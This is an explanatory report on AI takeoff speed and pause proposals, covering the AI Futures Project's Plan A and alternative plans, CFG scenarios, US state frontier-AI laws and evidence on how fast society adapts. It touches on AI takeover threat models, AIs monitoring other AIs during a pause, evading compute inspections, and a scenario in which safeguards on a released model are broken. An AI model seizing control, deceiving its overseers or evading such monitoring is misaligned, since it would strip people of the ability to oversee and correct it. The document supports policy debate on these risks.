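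The slowdown delays superintelligence by only a few months, so the difference between the endings comes more from who takes part than from speed alone. Centralising American compute gives OpenBrain a large enough lead to stop and rebuild its AI, and outsiders can see problems that the company might have ignored. But this cooperation is almost entirely American. China makes a deal only after both countries have superintelligence, so the two rivals share no rules during the takeoff.

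The endings also differ in the AI's design and in how well alignment turns out, so comparing them can't show how much a few months' delay alone is worth. According to *AI 2027*, the group finished the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last-second throw.

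### Plan A's agreement

In July 2026, the same group published a scenario about what governments should do instead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

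In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029, the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries have to act in their own interests. China shares American worries about disruption and loss of control. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

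Neither country trusts the other, so they begin with what is easiest to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare major purchases and sales of chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, though companies can still run existing models. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training a new model. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined the agreement.

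According to Hamamoto, declarations start with companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), which costs about $100 million. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, equal to about 2,800 H100s. They cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smuggling and discarded chips. Satellite images help them find half of the untraced chips, and governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

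This is possible because few factories make advanced chips and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. The monitoring equipment does not fully exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing it would take one to two years. Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, and the cost of later equipment at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

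### Open research and a slower climb

Research resumes in 2030, but companies have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo argues that openness would speed up safety research, let outsiders spot dangerous practices and make it harder for anyone to build secret loyalties into an AI. Companies still compete and do their own alignment research, while regulators ban the most dangerous methods.

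Because methods are public and progress is limited, companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The group wants this because otherwise a few executives, or one president, could control all the most powerful AIs. It should also weaken the incentive to race. In Gan's model, labs that publish everything immediately have no reason to hurry, because none of them can get ahead.

The agreement also steers companies towards improving AI with more chips instead of better algorithms, because a government can shut down a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. New data centres therefore go where the rival country could easily destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If either country breaks the deal, both lose the computing power they built under it, an arrangement the group calls *mutually assured compute destruction*.

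From 2030 to 2035, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top experts in every field. For the next five years, very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies watch them and report anything suspicious to people. In 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them some powers and development of superintelligence resumes.

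The longest pause therefore comes late, as Bostrom recommends, although late pauses raise the risk in Gan's baseline. Plan A keeps dangerous systems in use during the pause, so it depends both on guards and monitoring to contain them and on the AIs' research being far more productive than Gan assumed.

Plan A slows the arrival of superintelligence much more than it slows the effects of AI that is only as good as human experts, so society still changes quickly despite the long takeoff. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

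The more immediate problem is that if Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts are right and nobody acts earlier, the takeoff could be over before Plan A's president takes office. The group had already begun to favour a quicker start in August, when it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international agreement, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

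In September, Kokotajlo recommended to a Senate subcommittee that leading labs cut the share of their compute spent on AI research from about half to around 10%. The formula in Gan's race model, which takes some of its inputs from the project, implies that this would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to about 28 months. The delay would be useful but far shorter than the one Plan A is supposed to achieve.

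### Plans with less cooperation

The scenario also describes what the United States might do without a deal. The table gives Eli Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, for plans that begin in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from the Automated Coder to AI that could seize control from humans. The extra time is the difference from Plan D, and the last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

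| Plan | Takeoff | Extra time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** verified international slowdown | 6 years | 5 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| **B:** sabotage China's AI programme and use the added lead for safety | 2–3 years | 1–2 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| **C+:** slow American companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 6 months | 45% | 8–25% |
| **C:** the leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 5 weeks | 40% | 10–20% |
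| **D:** race at almost full speed | 1 year | None | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan D is closest to what is happening now. In that scenario, the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030, TED-AI late that year and artificial superintelligence in early 2031. Companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, but otherwise show very little restraint.

Verification is a problem in both Plan B and Plan C. In Plan C, China will not accept a deal unless it can inspect American data centres, which the United States refuses to allow. The leading company reluctantly pauses, then resumes when its competitors catch up. In Plan B, the United States merges its main AI companies into one project under the president. Other countries cannot check what the project is doing, and the conflict escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. The longer version of Plan B, with physical attacks, could gain two years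 but risks a war.

Under another proposal, Plan S, governments would stop frontier development indefinitely. The group is sympathetic to it and thinks it might be better than Plan A. But it expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse within about a decade, after which the race would restart with less progress on safety, because researchers would have had no new systems to study. Nate Soares, who thinks Plan A would probably fail as written, hopes it would at least produce evidence to convince governments to switch to Plan S.

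Lifland's estimates suggest that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover depends on more than the length of takeoff. Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds only about five weeks but raises that chance by 15 percentage points. Moving from Plan C to Plan A adds almost five years and raises it by 32 points. How companies use the time must therefore account for much of the benefit. Lifland assumes that researchers put 200 years of work into safety under Plan D and a million years under Plan A, with 200,000 times as much computing power.

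He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and his co-authors disagree most about what would happen in a race. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt), while under Plan A they all fall between 70% and 81%. Cooperation therefore raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's.

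### Objections to Plan A

#### Improbable political choices

Krier thinks the plan is politically naive because, for example, it relies on the Chinese state to let the public see what regulators are doing and why. Mowshowitz collects other doubts. One critic cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they were put in Canada so that the United States could easily attack them. Others think no deal is possible because China would never agree to stay behind and the United States would insist on staying ahead.

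An American president would struggle to win support for the terms. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that the United States starts with about 80% of the world's compute and China with about 8%, and that under Plan A the United States has 35% and China 20% by 2040. America's advantage shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. Publishing research would also remove most of America's lead in algorithms.

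The AI Futures Project replies that China's position will get worse as American AI improves, so a deal will look better to Beijing. Mowshowitz adds that governments can do things in a crisis that seemed impossible a few months earlier, as they did with lockdowns and cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is a good reason not to dismiss the plan as unthinkable, but in the pandemic governments were responding to deaths that were already happening, and they mostly acted at home, without having to let a rival inspect their most valuable industry.

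The scenario assumes that the United States acts wisely, so it tests whether China might accept such an offer, not whether the United States would make it. The scenario's own odds of 3% to 15% are largely an admission of this limit. In his interview, Kokotajlo gives 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens.

#### A faster takeoff if the deal collapses

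Tom Davidson of Forethought makes a more serious objection, that Plan A builds up the overhang that critics of pauses fear. Compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast, and a year's progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

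Under the plan, governments would respond to cheating by destroying the extra compute, but Davidson doubts that they would do it. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects an attack in return. Under this plan, a country that punished cheating by bombing its rival's data centres would lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since the cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly. By then this would wreck most of the economy, and even a few days' hesitation could be too long.

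Davidson suggests freezing the supply of chips first and letting AI improve slowly through software. Governments could add chips later if software proved too dangerous, whereas nobody would want to destroy valuable data centres already in use. The disadvantage is that software improvements leak more easily, and companies might have to use AI designs whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson supports Plan A's basic aim and is unsure which approach is safer, but his argument for keeping options open is persuasive, because a plan that depends on governments being willing to destroy most of their economies should avoid creating that choice for as long as possible.

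#### Better algorithms on ordinary computers

Limits on large data centres would fail if someone found an algorithm for building dangerous AI without them. In the online discussion of Plan A, a reader told the AI Futures Project that researchers might discover and publish such an algorithm. He wanted governments to restrict the exchange of new ideas, which is almost the opposite of the plan's open research.

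Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they had political support. Plan A also bans some dangerous lines of research. Another participant pointed out a problem with secrecy. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, either could run it secretly, and inspectors looking for large data centres would find nothing.

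Training frontier AI on small computers is not yet realistic. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest training run on scattered computers reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5% to 10% of the world's supply, which nobody could arrange in secret. But Astral Codex Ten accepts that this will change, and that no such agreement can work once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish by 2040 instead of pausing indefinitely.

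Hidden data centres are a nearer-term threat. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading labs had before the deal, and gives it less than a 10% chance of winning in this scenario. A reader objected that China might cheat anyway, because it would benefit from slower American progress even if its secret project failed. The estimate also depends on algorithms continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. An unexpected breakthrough would help a hidden project most, and could reach it within days through open research.

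#### The price of delay

Plan A would be a serious mistake if superintelligence were not coming soon. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok objected to giving up property rights and creating powerful institutions merely to gain time, and argued that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about making today's models safe. Larsen replied that Plan A lets AI capabilities rise from their present level to that of top experts before the long pause, and that many of AI's benefits would arrive in the meantime.

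Waiting is also dangerous, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime, or the agreement could collapse. Astral Codex Ten argues that these dangers justify limiting the delay to decades. The plan's economic forecasts are open to doubt. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares 50% growth in a year to "science fantasy". Slower growth would reduce the payments to citizens in the scenario, but the reason for seeking a deal would remain.

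Krier worries mainly that monitoring data centres and controlling most of the world's compute would give governments tools they could later abuse. The AI Futures Project answers that the American government can already take control of AI companies under existing law, and that publishing research would let everyone else see what the government sees. This is a fair reply about monitoring, but it is less convincing about the power to shut down most of the world's computing, which no government has today.

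The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks each side is reasonable given what it expects. He would oppose Plan A if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would lean towards it if he were sure that superintelligence was coming in 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he proposes that people agree now on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more willing to accept a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because developers have already passed several warning signs without slowing down.

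### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers a comparison from outside the AI Futures Project. It is not completely independent, because CFG sought informal feedback from the AI 2027 team. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI advances quickly or gradually and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control it. Each scenario has two endings, so the same starting conditions can lead to very different results.

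In "Plateau", AI progress slows because developers run short of good data. One ending is a "bright winter", in which investment collapses but useful AI keeps spreading and most people have time to adapt. In the other, a late breakthrough reaches an American company that lets anyone download its models. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for automated attacks that overwhelm small businesses and local governments. The United States, China and the European Union hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing the largest models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

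In "Plateau", slower progress is not enough by itself. The scenario also complicates Plan A's case for letting others catch up, because more people can misuse a powerful model when more people can use it freely. Plan A is meant to avoid this by publishing research methods while keeping the most capable models in monitored data centres.

"Diplomacy" is closer to Plan A. AI has already begun to speed up its own development when safety tests reveal hidden dangers in an American model and lead to a pause. A second incident in 2027 increases public pressure, and governments and companies start joint research and plan an international monitoring agency. In one ending, a licensing system has made AI safe and widely beneficial by 2032, although a few licensed companies dominate the market. In the other, trust breaks down and AI safety becomes a new source of conflict between the great powers.

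CFG explicitly assumes the alarming incident, much as Plan A assumes a wise American president. Governments in "Diplomacy" agree on a pause in both endings, but they keep trusting each other long enough to benefit from it in only one.

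## Evidence on how fast society adapts

Plans for a slow takeoff assume that society would use the extra time to adapt. They also assume that laws, physical defences, retraining and safety research take months or years however good the AI is. When companies race, takeoff lasts about a year in Eli Lifland's estimates and 18 months in Gan's model. Slowing takeoff could make a large difference if adaptation usually takes longer than that, but it would matter much less if AI could shorten adaptation as much as it shortens research.

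### Why some defences take longer than others

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would bring forward dangers such as cyberattacks, biological attacks and disruption to jobs, leaving less time to avoid them or prepare. They worry most about areas where AI speeds up a threat more than the defences against it.

The main example is biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing either one takes a year, and making and delivering the vaccine takes another year. If AI cuts each design job to a week, the attacker's time falls from a year to a week, while the defender's falls only from two years to just over one. The gap is even more dangerous if AI models that can help make biological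 weapons arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

In computer security, the defence is also software, and an AI that finds a flaw in a program can often write the fix too. Chan and colleagues therefore think attack and defence could both work as fast as AI allows, though the defenders' own organisations might still slow them down.

Some delays are purely administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that American regulators held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Better AI would not have shortened the notice period, but the government could have changed the rule. Only some of the time that adaptation takes is therefore fixed, such as the time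 needed to inject millions of people.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does a large share of research, total research effort would grow at close to the same rate as AI's intellectual work. They think this would happen even without recursive self-improvement.

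They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

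Faster technological progress would do more than make the same events happen sooner, because people would still think, talk and learn at their old speed and many institutions would keep their old schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual pace, ten years' worth of new technology would arrive in the year it took to pass a law.

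The comparison does not show that technology will advance ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. They also think AI advisers could help people make better decisions, though human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people could make them.

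Genewein and colleagues add that AI might cause a series of transformative changes instead of one. Society would then have to adapt repeatedly, and might still be adjusting to one change when the next arrived.

### What can wait for better AI

One response is to leave these problems to superintelligence, on the grounds that it can solve them if it does what people want, and that no other preparation will matter if it doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in putting more effort into the search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon be far better at it.

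Other problems arise before anyone has AI that can solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. That group would then control superintelligence once it existed, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities also disappear. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it built superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one country had built superintelligence, it would no longer have a reason to make the promise. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

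Negotiating treaties, training officials and replacing leaders can all take years. If voters became alarmed six months into a takeoff, it might be over before the next election.

Preparing now could also help governments use better AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive subjects cannot easily use the most powerful public models. Governments could approve secure versions and train staff before a crisis. Chan and colleagues recommend writing emergency plans in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking.

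These preparations are useful only if people remain in control of AI. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader argued that AI takeover is by far the most likely result of building superintelligence, so preventing anyone from building it matters much more than preparing for its other effects. Moorhouse agreed that other preparations look less important to someone who thinks takeover is very likely, but denied that one overwhelming danger justifies devoting all effort to preventing it.

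### Laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar frontier AI laws, which give some idea of how quickly legislators can act. All three laws require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first to require independent safety audits.

California passed an AI law quickly, in under nine months. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that the bill, SB 53, entered the state senate on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

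New York took longer to enact its RAISE Act, which was introduced on 5 March 2025, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Legislators approved it in June, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor had until the end of the year to act on it and could negotiate changes. She signed it on 19 December. In March 2026 she signed amendments that narrowed which developers the act covers, reduced penalties and, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), delayed enforcement until 2027.

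The Illinois law is harder to date because SB 315 started in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315) including organisational requirement* (2026) records that senators replaced the bill's entire text before passing it in May 2026. FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) shows that the sponsor had already filed a separate AI bill with the same name on 3 February, which is a fairer starting date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers' duties to have a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year after the rest of the law.

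The last column of the table imagines that an 18-month takeoff began on the day a legislator first proposed each law.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | In force | Time from proposal to force | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 6 months before the end of takeoff |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 4 months after the end |
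| Illinois SB 315, first duties | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 11 months | 7 months before the end |
| Illinois SB 315, safety frameworks and audits | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 23 months | 5 months after the end |

If takeoff lasted 12 months, the first Illinois duties would take effect about a month before it ended, and California's law about a week before it ended.

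California's twelve months also leave out an earlier, stricter bill, and counting from that bill, the state took about two years to get a law. The legislature passed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and set up a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 is based on the group's recommendations, and a California State Assembly analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor".

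Some supporters of these laws see them as a first step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to begin with transparency and use what they learn to write stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time for another round of legislation. Even at California's speed, passing two laws in succession would take two years, with no time to learn from the first.

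But legislators could have avoided some of these delays. New York chose to wait a year after signing its law before enforcing it. States can also copy one another. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Illinois modelled its bill on the other two, and that industry lobbyists encouraged this because they wanted a common national standard. Copying is probably one reason Illinois went from its first bill to a signed law in only five months.

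Governments can act much faster when they already have the necessary powers and don't have to wait a year for a new law. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), the American government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and the company turned them off for every customer within hours. The measure was crude because it also cut off Americans, whom the order had not targeted.

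### Computer security

AI is already finding software flaws in large numbers. Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Each flaw could have let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it.

This supports Chan and colleagues' view that AI can speed up defence as well as attack, but a draft correction protects nobody until the software's maintainers review it and release an update, and organisations install it. They often have to install it on machines that they cannot easily turn off. If AI finds flaws faster, more of the delay will be in these later stages. Small organisations with few technical staff may be especially slow to update, and attackers need only one computer without the update.

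Replacing a whole security system can take much longer. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so in 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, asked researchers to propose methods that would resist one. It published the first finished standards in August 2024, nearly eight years later. Organisations then had to find and replace the old encryption throughout their systems. An 18-month takeoff would last only about a fifth as long as NIST took to publish those standards.

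AI could probably shorten some of that work, such as testing whether a proposed method is secure, but it would do less to speed up the replacement of old equipment. NIST started long before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old encryption, which is the kind of early preparation MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend.

### Science and other work

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models to study how AI is changing scientists' work. Scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research.

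However, physical experiments have not kept pace. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the previous two years, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Checking AI's work also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. For someone who saved seven hours, that would be more than an hour and 45 minutes.

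How much time AI saves overall depends on how easily people can check its work. To check a prediction about a protein, for example, researchers have to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, who has built automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that robots can carry out only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to test the many ideas coming from AI.

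These findings are limited because Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and relied on the scientists' own reports of their productivity. A growing backlog of ideas can also be a good sign, because a laboratory that can test ten a year will probably do better if it chooses them from a hundred promising ones than if it has only ten.

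*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports a survey in which 98% of scientists expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. But the respondents had joined a special ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were likely to think well of AI. More than half of the average scientist's research messages were for reading and writing, which don't require a laboratory.

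AI safety research may have a similar bottleneck. AI could suggest thousands of ways to make models safer, but researchers would still have to test which ones work on the most capable systems. Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up safety research, but they also say nobody knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. Gan's race model, in which safety knowledge grows with the compute spent on it, leaves out the time people need to check the results.

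Writing code faster also doesn't speed up the whole job by as much. At Anthropic, code output has risen far more than the pace of model improvement.

AI has not yet had a large effect on employment, as Todd noted in a review of forecasts. This suggests that employers take time to reorganise work, but it is little evidence of how well workers would cope with a fast takeoff. Few workers have yet had to compete with an AI that can do their entire job, so there has been no real test of how quickly they could move to other work.

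### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that delays like these will largely determine how fast AI changes society. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will matter more.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also called electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI is unimportant.

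If they are right, the speed of takeoff matters less than many people think. A hospital that needs ten years to change how it treats patients will need most of that time whether AI takes one year or five to become superhuman. Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI executives ignore such obstacles because they expect superintelligence to remove them. They think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake, and so focus on slowing AI down.

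Kapoor and colleagues still want institutions to change. They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but worry that protecting the status quo can become a goal in itself. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Another example is clinical trials, which take years and are often given as a reason AI cannot cure diseases quickly. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps by using more computer simulations.

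Their argument is strongest for the effects of AI on professions and public services, which cannot change until many people do things differently. It is weaker for dangers that begin inside an AI company, which can use AI to build a better model without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Chan and colleagues warn that developers use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed.

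Slow adoption could make rapid AI progress more dangerous. People would see little change in their own lives and might assume that AI was not advancing quickly. Governments and businesses would also be slow to adopt AI for defence, while a criminal could start using a new model immediately. Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence) describes how a large lead in AI could matter before most of society has adapted. If being six months ahead in AI gave a country weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, it could probably impose its will on the rest of the world.

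Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will improve itself so easily, because they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. They cite the study by Kirgis and colleagues and plan to repeat such tests with newer models. If the newer models do well, there would be more reason to worry about a fast takeoff inside an AI company, even if ordinary businesses were still adopting AI slowly.

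They also expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They call this the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience also takes time to build, so their position gives some support to a slower takeoff, if people use that time to do the work.

### Whether people would use the extra time

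New York had more time than California to complete its law, but did not produce a stronger one. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, the final text required less of developers than the version legislators had passed in June. A longer takeoff would give both supporters and opponents of regulation more time to prepare.

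A slower takeoff would also give criminals longer to use each new capability. Even if computing costs fell only fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative estimate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million after 18 months and about $240,000 after six years. By the end of a six-year takeoff, a small group might therefore be able to afford a dangerous capability that only a government could afford at the start.

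Costs would still fall in a fast takeoff, but much more capable AI would already exist by the time small groups could afford the older capability. People could use that AI for defence if they controlled it, but if they did not, it would be a bigger problem than criminals using the older capability.

Competition could also do more damage over a longer period because, as in the race models, careful countries might lower their safety standards to keep up with reckless ones. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people tend to spend more on protecting themselves as they get richer. If AI made society much wealthier before it became catastrophically dangerous, people might insist on more caution. In the online discussion, a reader doubted that this could happen without a pause.

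MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to make an intelligence explosion more gradual. A leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage, or governments could agree on safety tests that developers must complete before releasing a model. They also suggest, as OpenAI did in 2023, that starting earlier could make progress more gradual. The same reader called this last idea reckless because nobody knows exactly how capable AI must be before self-improvement takes off.

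Even a modest slowdown could be worth having. Cotra would welcome a year or two to absorb technology that would otherwise have arrived in 2100 before facing the technology of 2200. Judging by the state laws, though, it takes about that long to pass and enforce one fairly weak law.

To avoid wasting that time, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise people might get used to each small advance and never decide that it was time to act. The reader in the online discussion objected that it might be too late by the time anyone could confirm such an event. It would certainly be late to start drafting a law, which would take another year to come into force even at California's speed. Governments would need to have already passed a law written to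 take effect when the event occurs.

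## The record of coordination among developers and governments

No country has a law that would slow AI development if a specified event occurred. People have been asking for a slowdown since March 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for one too. Companies and governments have responded with many new checks, such as tests and audits, but almost no limits on how fast developers may go.

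### The 2023 letter and the promises that followed

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

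The letter asked for a limit on speed, and no leading company agreed to it. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail.

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a certain level. However, each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether a model had exceeded it.

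In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) of Anthropic still argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. He thinks nobody could have used the time well, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nate Soares disagreed at the time because he thought researchers already had years of work to do on existing models.

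### Anthropic's June proposal

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued that the world should have the option to slow down in case AI began building its own successors, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

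A pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark think verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

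Countries have solved similar coordination problems before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but building the inspections and trust took decades. That treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

Favaro and Clark say that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company led. In Gan's race model, one lab's restraint is slightly more useful, providing about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

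Many critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. The company had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, interviewed in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called a slowdown "literally impossible" and said Musk would never agree to one.

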